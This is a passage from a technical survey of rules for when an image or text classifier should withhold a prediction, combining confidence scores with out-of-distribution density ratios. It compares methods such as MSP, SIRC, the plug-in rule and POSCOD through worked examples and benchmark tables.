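Narasimhan and colleagues' constants already include this share. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a similar rule that keeps it separate. If π is the share of OOD inputs, their rule is to refuse when

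conditional risk + (cost of answering an OOD input − cost of refusing one) × π / (1 − π) × density ratio

is greater than the cost of refusing an ID input. Suppose that a wrong answer on an ID input costs 7, refusing an ID input costs 1, answering an OOD input costs 18 and refusing one costs nothing. With 10% of inputs OOD, these costs give exactly the constants in the table. With 1% OOD, the fourth input scores 0.84 + 0.07 = 0.91, which is below 1, and the system should answer it. The decision changes when about 2% of inputs are OOD. At 1%, the system should refuse only the third input, the one with low confidence.

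Both models count any answer to an OOD input as a mistake, even a correct label for a cartoon cat. If the classifier labels some OOD inputs correctly, the OOD term should shrink by the fraction it gets right. Suppose 80% of the OOD pictures resembling the second input were cartoon cats, all labelled "cat". The OOD term would fall from 0.120 to 0.024 and the sum to 0.038, so the system should answer. Adding a penalty for withholding a correct answer on a cartoon would favour answering even more. The best rule for semantic shift therefore refuses too often under covariate shift, even when the probabilities are known exactly.

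### Detecting OOD inputs and avoiding mistakes

For pure detection, no score beats the density ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging inputs from the highest ratio to the lowest catches the most OOD inputs for any given rate of false alarms. Suppose three kinds of picture make up 60%, 30% and 10% of ID inputs and 10%, 20% and 70% of OOD inputs, so their density ratios are 0.17, 0.67 and 7. Flagging the third kind catches 70% of OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of ID inputs. Adding the second kind brings these figures to 90% and 40%. Adding the first kind instead of the second would bring them to 80% and 70%, which is worse on both counts.

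Heng and Soh applied the same lemma to telling right predictions from wrong ones. The best score for this is the input's probability among right predictions divided by its probability among wrong ones. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability that the prediction is right.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the density ratio for OOD detection does not depend on the prediction loss, so it would be the same for an excellent classifier and a useless one. They also divide expected loss into a part that is unavoidable because the input itself is ambiguous and a remainder, which they call regret, that the best possible predictor would avoid. Researchers often use OOD detection to test whether a method measures this second part, the model's ignorance.

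Which inputs a system should refuse first depends on whether the goal is to reduce mistakes or regret. Suppose one input has an expected loss of 0.35, of which 0.05 is regret, and another has an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.20 is regret. The system should refuse the first input before the second to reduce mistakes, but the second before the first to reduce regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a system has to limit both, the best score is a weighted sum of the unavoidable loss and the regret, with at least half the weight on regret.

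A comparison of fourteen methods of measuring uncertainty used images that many people had labelled, with the spread of the labels standing in for the true probabilities. Some methods ranked at the top on one task and the bottom on another. A good result on out-of-distribution detection is therefore weak evidence that a score measures what the model has failed to learn.

### Why no threshold on MSP is enough

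Chow's rule and a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) both use only the top-class probability. Narasimhan and colleagues show that such rules can fail completely when some inputs belong to a class missing from the training data, even if the classifier has learned the known classes perfectly.

Suppose the pet classifier also receives pictures of cars. For one picture, the true probabilities are 33% each for cat, dog and rabbit and 1% for car. For another, they are 1% for each pet and 97% for car. The classifier can only divide the probability among pets, so it gives each pet one third in both cases. Both pictures therefore have an MSP of 0.33, and every threshold refuses both or neither. If only detection errors count, the two kinds of error are equally bad and half of all inputs are cars, the best rule is to refuse when the probability of a car is above one half, which means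 answering the first picture and refusing the second.

The failure doesn't depend on the equal probabilities, which make the answer for the first picture wrong about two times in three and so give a reason to refuse that picture too. Suppose instead that the first picture had probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.04 for rabbit and 0.01 for car, and the second had 0.090, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.901. The classifier would give "cat" a probability of 0.91 both times, but that answer would have a 0.90 chance of being right for the first picture and a 0.09 chance for the second.

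MSP can rank inputs in the wrong order. A picture with probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.05 for rabbit and 0.05 for car has an MSP of 0.63. A picture with probabilities of 0.095, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.900 for the same classes, in the same order, has an MSP of 0.95, because nearly all the pets that look like it are cats. Narasimhan and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with four clusters of points, one of which was missing from training. Points from the missing cluster tended to get a higher MSP and a higher maximum logit than the others. A threshold on the margin between the two highest probabilities can fail for the same reason.

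A simpler simulation had two overlapping classes on a line, centred on either side of zero. Points far from zero were rare outliers, but the classifier classified them with high confidence. MSP flagged the points near zero, which were common but ambiguous. Refusing those points, as Chow's rule does, would be right for avoiding mistakes but wrong for detecting outliers.

In the missing-class case, the best rule can also be written as refusing when MSP is *above* a threshold, which Narasimhan and colleagues call the precise opposite of the usual practice. However, the threshold is different for every input, and setting it requires the true probabilities with the missing class included. This doesn't mean that a system should refuse its most confident predictions. These are worst cases, and on real photographs MSP often does reasonably well, as it did in Xia and Bouganis's tests. But this depends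 on unfamiliar objects happening to receive a low MSP, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

### Limiting refusals of ordinary inputs

Costs for OOD inputs are often as hard to set as costs for refusals, so the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues also gives two models based on limits. Both minimise the selective risk on ID inputs and require the system to accept at least a given share of them. One also caps the share of OOD inputs it accepts, while the other requires at least a given share of accepted inputs to be ID. In both, as in the cost model, the best score is the conditional risk plus a constant times the density ratio.

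Only some of the models require knowing how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system accepts 90% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, about 98% of the accepted inputs are ID. If half are OOD, only about 82% are. The system would therefore meet a requirement that at least 95% of accepted inputs be ID in the first case but not in the second. A limit on the percentage of OOD inputs accepted would give the same result in both cases, because the system accepts 20% of them either way.

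Franc and colleagues used synthetic data to compare different weightings of the conditional risk and the density ratio, requiring the system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The error rate on accepted ID inputs was 15.7% with the density ratio alone, 14.3% with a fixed weight on the ratio, and 13.3% with a weight chosen to suit the limits. The conditional risk alone could not meet the limits. Among the three untuned scores, the standard AUROC metric for separating ID from OOD inputs ranked the density ratio first and the conditional risk last, while OSCR, which also takes account of classification accuracy, reversed the order.

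Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, moved one of the limits into the quantity to minimise. A user chooses the smallest share of ID inputs that the system must accept, t, and a weight α between 0 and 1 for accepting OOD inputs. The system then minimises

(1 − α) × selective risk on ID inputs + α × share of OOD inputs accepted.

It gains nothing by accepting more ID inputs than it has to, so it accepts exactly the share t. Selective risk is an average over the accepted ID inputs, so each one contributes its conditional risk divided by t. The problem then resembles filling a quota as cheaply as possible. Each accepted input fills part of the quota in proportion to P_in(x), and the cost per unit filled is (1 − α) / t × conditional risk + α × density ratio. Rescaling this gives the score

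conditional risk + α × t / (1 − α) × density ratio.

The system accepts inputs from the lowest score upwards until it has accepted the share t of ID inputs.

With α at 0.5 and t at 0.9, the weight on the ratio is 0.9. The four inputs in the table, in the same order, score 0.11, 0.56, 0.245 and 0.48. The poor photograph of a pet is now the second most acceptable, ahead of the possible lynx, which the earlier constants ranked above it. Which of them the system refuses depends on the rest of the ID inputs, because these determine the score at which the quota is full.

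None of the quantities in this version depends on the share of OOD inputs, unlike in Narasimhan and colleagues' version, which sets a budget for refusals across all inputs. A system that accepts 90% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs refuses 17% of all inputs when one in ten is OOD, and 45% when half are. To stay within a budget of 20%, it would have to start answering more OOD inputs as they became more common. Franc and colleagues see this as a practical reason to prefer their version, since the share is usually unknown and often changes.

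That is a good argument when the aim is to protect users with ordinary inputs from refusals. But if the limit comes from the time of the people who handle refusals, a guarantee about ID inputs alone will not keep their workload down, because they have to deal with every refused input. The harm also still depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. If a system accepts 5% of OOD inputs, it answers an average of 0.5 OOD inputs per 1,000 inputs when 1% are OOD, and 25 when half are. The new version leaves this share out of the rule, but choosing α sensibly still requires a rough idea of it.

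### Why ID data alone are not enough

A classifier trained on ID data can estimate the conditional risk. Estimating the density ratio also requires information about the OOD distribution, which the ID data do not contain. Franc and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in general, the ratio cannot be estimated from ID data alone.

Their theorem uses a standard definition of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A method learns the rule if, given enough ID examples, it will almost certainly come as close as desired to the lowest possible cost while accepting nearly the required share of ID inputs. "Distribution-free" means that a number of examples fixed in advance must be enough for every combination of ID and OOD distributions. Franc and colleagues showed that no method can meet this requirement from ID data alone if there are even two different refusal rules to choose between.

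ID data alone cannot determine the best rule. Suppose that ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the classifier never makes a mistake on them, and that the system must accept at least half of them. In one world, OOD inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and in another they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best rule accepts the upper half in the first world and the lower half in the second, and so accepts no OOD inputs in either. But the ID data are identical in both worlds, so collecting more would not show which rule to use. Any rule that accepts at least half of the ID inputs accepts some share a of the lower half and at least 1 − a of the upper half, so in one of the two worlds it accepts at least 50% of OOD inputs.

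The formal proof relies on a 2022 conference paper by Fang and colleagues, which showed that a version of the problem with fixed costs is impossible to learn from ID data. Franc and colleagues showed that a method that learned their version would also solve the fixed-cost version. The theorem rules out only a method that is certain to work on all OOD inputs, so a given score may still work well on those that a given system meets.

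When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, so that both can produce the same input, the best decision can depend on how common OOD inputs are, which ID data don't reveal. Removing the overlap does not always help. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that, for rules based on fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take more than 10 to the power of 7,000 forms, so the guarantee is of little practical use. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Their more encouraging results include the case where OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style.

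### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough for detection. They distinguish uniform learning, where one number of training examples suffices for every distribution the assumptions allow, from non-uniform learning, where the number can depend on the distribution. Every row of the table assumes that no input can come from both distributions.

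| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| OOD inputs are at least a known distance from all ID inputs | Yes | If the ID inputs lie within a known, limited range |
| The ID or the OOD density changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the ID inputs lie within a known, limited range |
| The ID inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
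| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an expected error below π × (1 − π), where π is the share of OOD inputs (first row). With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the 10% error of a system that accepts everything.

The problem is much easier when ID and OOD inputs are separated by a minimum distance. The system can accept any input that lies within that distance of a training example and refuse the rest. It then never accepts an OOD input, and as the training set grows it accepts nearly all ID inputs. This rule is the k-nearest-neighbours score with k set to 1 and the threshold set to the minimum distance, which gives some theoretical support to a method already in use. However, the rule requires knowing the distance, and the number of training examples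 needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Gradual change in the density works in a similar way. If the OOD density is zero at every ID input and can rise only slowly from there, few OOD inputs can lie close to a training example. If instead the ID density changes gradually, the system can estimate it and accept inputs only where it is high enough.

For a convex region, the natural method is to accept everything inside the tightest convex boundary around the training examples. This fails if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle. A polygon with any finite number of corners on the edge leaves out almost all of the edge, so the system refuses nearly every new ID input. A distribution with a density can't concentrate on the edge like this, which is why the last row of the table allows non-uniform learning. But it can concentrate arbitrarily close to the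 edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all such distributions.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have properties of this kind. This is plausible for far-OOD inputs, but their assumptions also make the best refusal rule much simpler. If no input can come from both distributions, the density ratio is zero for every ID input and infinite for every OOD input. The system should then refuse everything outside the ID region and apply Chow's rule inside it, and the weight on the ratio no longer matters. The fourth input in the table, with a top-class probability of 0.88 and a ratio of 0.4, could not occur under these assumptions.

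The two terms have to be traded off for near-OOD inputs, where the assumptions are also hardest to defend. In the previous section's experiments, even a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples could not fully separate them from ID images using a network's features. The alternative to relying on the assumptions is to collect some evidence about the OOD distribution. Narasimhan and colleagues' loss-based estimator and Franc and colleagues' POSCOD method do this with unlabelled inputs, which can be recorded while a system is in use.

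## Rules that combine the scores in practice

The best refusal rule depends on the true chance of a mistake and the true density ratio, which engineers don't know. They substitute a confidence score and an OOD score, or collect extra data to estimate the true values better. The rules differ in how they combine the two numbers, but the data available for estimating those numbers matters more than the formula.

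### Two separate gates

The simplest rule, which Li and colleagues argued for in their 2026 paper, sets a separate threshold for each score. It works with any pair of scores.

Suppose the pet classifier answers only when MSP is at least 0.80 and the input's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average is at most 10. It would answer for a photograph with an MSP of 0.95 and a distance of 6. The scores don't have to share a scale because each has its own threshold. If the system records which threshold an input failed, the engineer can see whether it is withholding predictions on ambiguous pictures or unfamiliar ones.

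Like the separate limits in the previous section, the two gates let through inputs that only just meet both requirements. The system classifies a picture with an MSP of 0.81 and a distance of 9.9 but withholds a prediction for one with an MSP of 0.99 and a distance of 10.1, even though the second is probably less risky.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies one score by a constant and adds it to the other, so a very confident prediction can make up for a slightly unfamiliar input. The best rule has this form, but ordinary scores create two problems.

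The first problem is that the scores have different scales. MSP lies between 0 and 1, while a Mahalanobis distance can run into the hundreds, so a badly chosen weight can make the combined score depend almost entirely on one of them. Heng and Soh found it simplest to choose the weight so that both scores have about the same magnitude.

The other problem is that the OOD score reorders ordinary inputs. Suppose the weight makes one standard deviation of familiarity worth 0.1 of MSP. One ordinary pet photograph has an MSP of 0.85 and is one standard deviation more familiar than average, and another has an MSP of 0.95 and is one standard deviation less familiar than average. The sums are 0.95 and 0.85, so the system ranks the first photograph higher, although the second answer is more likely to be right. Xia and Bouganis object to weighted sums for this reason. A weight large enough to catch OOD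 inputs makes the system worse at separating right answers from mistakes on ID inputs.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) to avoid this. Its score is

−(maximum confidence − confidence) × (1 + exp(−b × (familiarity − a))).

Confidence is either MSP, whose maximum is 1, or negative entropy, whose maximum is 0. Familiarity is either the negative residual or the L1 norm of the features (the sum of their absolute values), which tends to be lower for OOD inputs. The first bracket is the gap between the confidence and its maximum, and the second is a penalty that multiplies this gap. The system refuses inputs whose score is below a threshold.

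The constant a is the familiarity at which the penalty equals 2, and b controls how quickly the penalty grows below that point. By default, a is three standard deviations below the average familiarity of ID inputs, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. An engineer can compute both from ID data alone. With these defaults, MSP as the confidence score and a threshold of −0.2, the system requires the following MSPs.

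| Familiarity compared with the ID average | Penalty | MSP needed for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.39 | 0.98 |

Most ID inputs have a penalty close to 1, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as MSP would. The two pet photographs score −0.15 and −0.06, so the more confident prediction ranks higher again. Lowering a and raising b would keep SIRC closer to MSP, but the OOD score would contribute less.

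The same property protects SIRC from a weak OOD score. If an unusual input gets a normal OOD score, the penalty stays near 1 and the decision depends on the confidence score. Xia and Bouganis tested this on frames from colonoscopy videos, which looked more familiar than ordinary photographs by the residual score. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, combining residual with entropy through SIRC raised the share of frames accepted from 17.6% to 18.1%. Adding residual to energy, as ViM does, raised it from 14.2% to 44.6%.

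Across nine OOD datasets, using SIRC to combine the residual score with entropy cut the average share of OOD images accepted from 38% to 30%. The share of misclassified ID images accepted stayed at 54%. More than 60% of the average improvement came from one dataset of random noise, where the share accepted fell from 52% to 5%. On images from classes closely related to the training classes, the share accepted rose from 58.5% to 58.9%.

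SIRC can accept very unfamiliar inputs if the model classifies them very confidently. An MSP of 0.9999 leaves a shortfall of only 0.0001, so with the threshold at −0.2 the system refuses the input only if its familiarity is more than ten standard deviations below average. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC in effect checks for low confidence and unfamiliarity together, whereas the best rule refuses an input on the density ratio alone if the ratio is high enough.

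SIRC's protection against a weak second score is also not guaranteed. When Heng and Soh applied SIRC to CLIP, its AURC on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 0.163, compared with 0.091 for MSP. The test involved no shift, so the OOD score must have disturbed the ranking of ID predictions, which the formula is meant to prevent. On EVA, the figures were much closer, at 0.037 for SIRC and 0.033 for MSP. SIRC is therefore worth comparing with plain MSP on labelled ID data before use.

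### The black-box plug-in rule

Narasimhan and colleagues took the formula for the best rule and plugged existing scores into it. They call the method "black-box" because it accepts any confidence score and any OOD score, whatever produced them. The system refuses when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × confidence − c_out / familiarity < 1 − 2 × c_in − c_out,

where c_in is the cost of refusing an ID input and c_out the cost of answering an OOD input. This is the best rule rearranged, with familiarity standing for the inverse of the density ratio. With c_in at 0.1 and c_out at 0.2, take the picture that could be a cat or a lynx, which had a top-class probability of 0.98 and a density ratio of 0.6. Its familiarity is 1/0.6, or 1.67, so the left side is 0.686 − 0.120 = 0.566. This is below the threshold of 0.6, and the system refuses.

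But ordinary OOD scores are not density ratios. If the familiarity score were an L1 norm of 300, the second term would shrink from 0.120 to less than 0.001. The left side would be about 0.685, and the system would answer. The rule would then be almost the same as a threshold on MSP. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the rule's loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the two estimates. This guarantee helps only if the OOD score closely estimates the ratio.

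The rule was tested on an ImageNet classifier with no OOD data for training. Half of the test inputs were OOD, and accepting an OOD input counted three times as much as accepting a misclassified ID input. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), with residual as the OOD score for both combined rules.

| OOD test images | MSP | SIRC | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
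| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in rule beat plain MSP on five datasets and did worse on the other three. SIRC improved on MSP by less on those five but was never noticeably worse than it. An engineer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like might reasonably prefer SIRC.

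### Learning the density ratio from recorded inputs

Narasimhan and colleagues train their loss-based rule on the labelled ID training set and on unlabelled inputs, both ID and OOD, recorded while the system is in use.

Their "decoupled" loss trains two outputs. One is an ordinary classifier that learns the known classes from ID data. The other learns to tell the ID training inputs from the recorded ones, and so estimates how much more common each kind of input is in the recording than in the ID data. The costs don't appear in the loss, so an engineer can change them later without retraining the network.

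The second output still needs a correction, because the recording also contains ID inputs. If a share m of the recording is ID, then

frequency in the recording / frequency in the ID data = m + (1 − m) × density ratio.

For inputs that are certainly ID, the density ratio is zero and the left side equals m, so averaging the network's estimates over such inputs gives m. The formula then gives the density ratio for any other input. Suppose m is 0.9 and a new picture is 1.4 times as common in the recording as in the ID data. Its density ratio is (1.4 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 5. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies errors by ten, so an estimate of 1.45 instead of 1.40 would give a ratio of 5.5. The network therefore has to be more accurate when OOD inputs are rarer in the recording.

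The "coupled" loss instead adds a reject class to the classifier. Every ID example counts once towards its own class and 1 − c_in times towards the reject class, and every OOD example counts c_out times towards the reject class. It may seem odd to train the network to reject ID examples, but this sets the standard that a known class has to beat. For an input with top-class probability p, a perfectly trained network weighs p against 1 − c_in + c_out × density ratio. It therefore refuses when

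(1 − p) + c_out × density ratio > c_in,

which is the best rule when a mistake on an ID input costs 1. With c_in at 0.1 and c_out at 0.2, the possible lynx has a weight of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 for the reject class, so the system refuses it. A change in costs means training the network again.

POSCOD, by Franc and colleagues, also learns from a recording but handles the correction differently. It trains a small classifier on the network's features to tell the ID sample from the recording. When the recording contains the same kind of input as the ID sample, the probability that such an input came from the ID sample can't get close to 1. The usual choice of output function would be a sigmoid, which doesn't account for this limit because it can give any probability between 0 and 1.

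Suppose there are 1,000 ID pictures and 1,000 recorded pictures, half of them ID. A typical pet photograph is then twice as common in the ID sample as in the recording, so the highest possible probability is two thirds. POSCOD's corrected sigmoid is

probability of the ID sample = 1 / (1 + a + exp(weighted sum of the features)),

where a is a learned constant that isn't related to the a in SIRC. In this example a should come out at 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 1/1.5, or two thirds. The value of a also reveals that half of the recording is OOD. A picture with a probability of one third then has a density ratio of 3, and one at the ceiling has a ratio of 0.

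The system adds this ratio to 1 − MSP, using the weight from the formula for the best rule, and sets the threshold to accept the required share of ID inputs. The corrected sigmoid is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. POSCOD also assumes that the OOD distribution contains no ordinary ID inputs, because the method couldn't separate these from the ID part of the recording.

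Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with ImageNet as the ID data and a recording that was half OOD. The table shows the risk as a percentage, averaged over every required level of ID acceptance. The risk gives equal weight to mistakes on accepted ID inputs and to the share of OOD inputs accepted, so lower is better. SSB-hard contains photographs from 980 classes that are not among ImageNet's 1,000 but are often similar to them, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants. ASH is an existing OOD score that simplifies the network's internal activations before computing the logits.

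| Score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| MSP plus ASH | 18.7 | 6.8 |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's density ratio | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| POSCOD (1 − MSP plus the density ratio) | 6.4 | 4.2 |

A weighted sum with ASH improved results on the plants but worsened them on the near-OOD images. POSCOD was far better on both. Its density ratio alone did worse than MSP on the plants, so the gain depends on both terms. The sum still reached 7.3 and 5.2 with an ordinary sigmoid instead of the corrected one, so most of the improvement comes from having the recording rather than from the correction.

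The comparison with MSP and ASH is uneven, however, because Franc and colleagues split each of these OOD datasets at random, trained POSCOD on one half and tested on the other. SSB-hard has about 50 images per class, so POSCOD's training data typically included around 25 images of each "unknown" class, unlabelled and mixed with ID images, while MSP and ASH used none. The result is good evidence for a system whose OOD inputs keep coming from the same sources, such as a wildlife camera that often photographs the same unlisted species, but it is weak evidence of how POSCOD would handle a new kind of input.

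Narasimhan and colleagues tested both situations with a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the recording contained random pictures from the internet and the OOD test images were house numbers, the loss-based rule had a risk-coverage area of 0.289. The black-box rule, which used no OOD data, did better, with 0.223. When the recording contained other house numbers, the loss-based rule improved to 0.221, even though only 10% of that recording was OOD. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. On a set of resized scenes, the loss-based rule trained with random pictures had an area of 0.187, while MSP had about 0.39.

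Franc and colleagues also compared SIRC and the weighted sum more fairly by using the same density ratio, learned from labelled OOD images, in both rules. On SSB-hard, SIRC scored 13.2 with its default constants and 6.6 with the best constants for the test set. The weighted sum scored 6.1 with the weight from the formula and 5.9 with the best weight. Most of SIRC's disadvantage here therefore comes from default constants that don't suit a density ratio, and little comes from the shape of the rule.

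### Learning from the classifier's own mistakes

Labelled ID data can improve a refusal rule too, even when no OOD data are available. Heng and Soh adapted the Mahalanobis distance and KNN scores to compare an input with examples the classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The KNN version finds the nearest examples in each group, usually 25 to 50, and averages the logarithms of their distances. The score is the average for the wrong group minus the average for the right group. If all the nearest wrong examples are at a distance of 4 and all the nearest right ones are at 2, the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. If both distances are 3, the score is zero.

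The Mahalanobis version keeps a set of class averages and a measure of spread for each group. It gives the best possible ranking if the features in each group follow normal distributions. The KNN version does not assume normal distributions, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples in both groups grows without limit.

Heng and Soh then added each score to the logit margin. The table shows average AURC, where lower is better. In both image columns, one test set contained only ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the others mixed these with shifted images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

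| Score | CLIP, seven image test sets | EVA, four image test sets | Amazon reviews, including new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.139 |
| SIRC | 0.148 | 0.059 | 0.140 |
| Logit margin | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.141 |
| Adapted KNN + margin | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Adapted Mahalanobis + margin | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.139 |

On images, about four-fifths of the improvement over MSP came from the margin alone, which needs no extra data. The adapted scores added a smaller but consistent gain. On the reviews, where MSP beat the margin, the best combination was adapted Mahalanobis with MSP, at 0.136. It generally seems best to start from whichever confidence score works better alone.

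Heng and Soh see it as an advantage that their approach doesn't need to treat ID and OOD inputs separately, since it groups every input by whether the classifier gets it right or wrong. In principle this handles the cartoon cat correctly, because a correct answer counts as correct whatever the picture looks like. In their experiments, though, the examples in both groups came from the ordinary training data, so the scores can help with shifted inputs only if the classifier's mistakes on those inputs resemble its mistakes on ordinary ones.

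If a network labels its whole training set correctly, the group of misclassified examples is empty, and the engineer needs separate labelled data. A small amount can be enough. With CLIP on ImageNet, adapted KNN plus the margin had an AURC of 0.040 using all the labelled images, 0.042 using 10% and 0.046 using 1%. At 0.1%, or about one image per class, its AURC was 0.048, the same as the margin alone. The Mahalanobis version rose to 0.105 at 1%, because it has to estimate an average for every class in both groups.

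### Adapting the network to each kind of failure

*TrustLoRA* changes the network instead of the formula. Training a network to give low confidence on new classes can make it worse at detecting its own errors on altered pictures of known classes, so *TrustLoRA* trains a separate low-rank adapter for each task and then merges the adapters.

An adapter is a small correction to a layer's weights. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. A rank-4 adapter for it is the product of a 512 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 512 matrix, which together contain 4,096 numbers. TrustLoRA fixes the second matrix at random values and trains only the 2,048 numbers in the first, leaving the original weights unchanged.

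The adapter for covariate shift uses AugMix, which trains the network to give similar probabilities for a picture and for altered versions of it. The adapter for semantic shift uses outlier exposure, so it needs a collection of images from outside the known classes. The merged correction is

(1 − α) × covariate adapter + α × semantic adapter.

The network then classifies the input with this correction added, and the system withholds the prediction if MSP is below a single threshold. An engineer can change α without retraining, or remove the adapters to restore the original network. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well, and the main experiments used 0.5.

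The tests mixed corrupted CIFAR-100 images with images from new classes. At the mildest level of corruption, AURC was 0.164 for the original network, 0.141 with only the AugMix adapter, 0.147 with only the outlier adapter and 0.130 with both. Replacing MSP with SIRC on the network with the AugMix adapter lowered AURC only from 0.141 to 0.140, so in this case changing the network helped much more than changing the formula.

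Merged adapters had a better AURC than a network trained on both tasks together at the mildest corruption level (0.130 compared with 0.139), but a worse one at the next level (0.149 compared with 0.143). These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that adapters outperform joint training. The case for adapters therefore rests more on their flexibility and how little training they need than on better refusals. The covariate shifts were all artificial corruptions, the kind of change AugMix prepares a network for. AugMix might help less with drawings or photographs from a new camera.

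### How much a second score helps

In 2026, Li and colleagues retested many of these rules on common benchmarks. They combined each ID test set with near-OOD or far-OOD images and gave equal weight to ID mistakes and accepted OOD inputs.

A system with two gates can be scored with two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC (DS stands for "double scoring"). DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach on the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall, the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. In the earlier example with 80 pets and 20 cars, the system answered 70 inputs and labelled 63 pets correctly, so precision was 63/70, or 90%, and recall was 63/80, or 79%. F1 was 2 × 63 / (70 + 80), or 84%. DS-AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve obtained by taking the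 lowest risk that any pair of thresholds can give at each level of ID coverage.

Both measures use the test data's labels to choose the thresholds, so adding a gate can't make the result worse. If the OOD score is useless, its threshold can be set so low that every input passes, and only MSP then determines which predictions are withheld. Even a random score might, at some threshold, exclude a few mistakes in that particular test set. A better DS-F1 or DS-AURC therefore shows what a pair of scores could achieve with ideal thresholds, which an engineer would not have in practice.

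The table gives AURC for the single scores and DS-AURC for the two-gate rules. Lower is better.

| Rule | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in rule (MSP and residual) | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Two gates (MSP and ViM) | 0.198 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
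| Two gates (MSP and Mahalanobis) | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

SIRC and the plug-in rule stayed close to MSP, slightly better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet. Narasimhan and colleagues reported larger gains for the plug-in rule on five of their eight ImageNet comparisons, though it did worse on textures. They used a different type of network and a heavier penalty for accepting OOD inputs, which favours rules that give more weight to the OOD score. Together, these results suggest that the gains depend on the network, the penalty and the test images.

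Adding a second gate helped mainly on far-OOD inputs. With ViM, the area fell by 13% on CIFAR-100 and 17% on ImageNet for far-OOD inputs, compared with 2% and 4% for near-OOD inputs. Even with ideal thresholds, pairing MSP with any of the 12 OOD detectors raised the best F1 on ImageNet with near-OOD images from 70.55% to at most 70.70%.

Some of the far-OOD benefit seems to remain without ideal thresholds. In one test on handwritten digits, with thresholds chosen in advance on other data, two gates had an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single gate.

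On near-OOD inputs, better training reduced the area more than adding a second score did. Li and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 network with a combination of methods they call SURE+, which mixes training images together, favours solutions that are stable under small changes to the weights, and averages the weights during training. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, and the near-OOD area with MSP alone fell from 0.202 to 0.173. Adding a second score to the original network had reduced the area to 0.196 at best. On far-OOD inputs, SURE+ reduced the area from 0.368 to 0.314, and adding a second gate based on KNN reduced it further to 0.253.

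### Choosing a rule for the available data

The experiments used different networks, costs and measures, so they don't give a single ranking of the rules. They do show fairly clearly which data each rule needs.

| Available data | Rule to try first | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's outputs | MSP or logit margin | Confidently classified inputs from new classes |
| Unlabelled ID inputs and their features | SIRC | Near-OOD inputs, where it adds little |
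| Labelled ID examples, including many mistakes | Logit margin plus adapted KNN | Shifts that cause new kinds of mistake |
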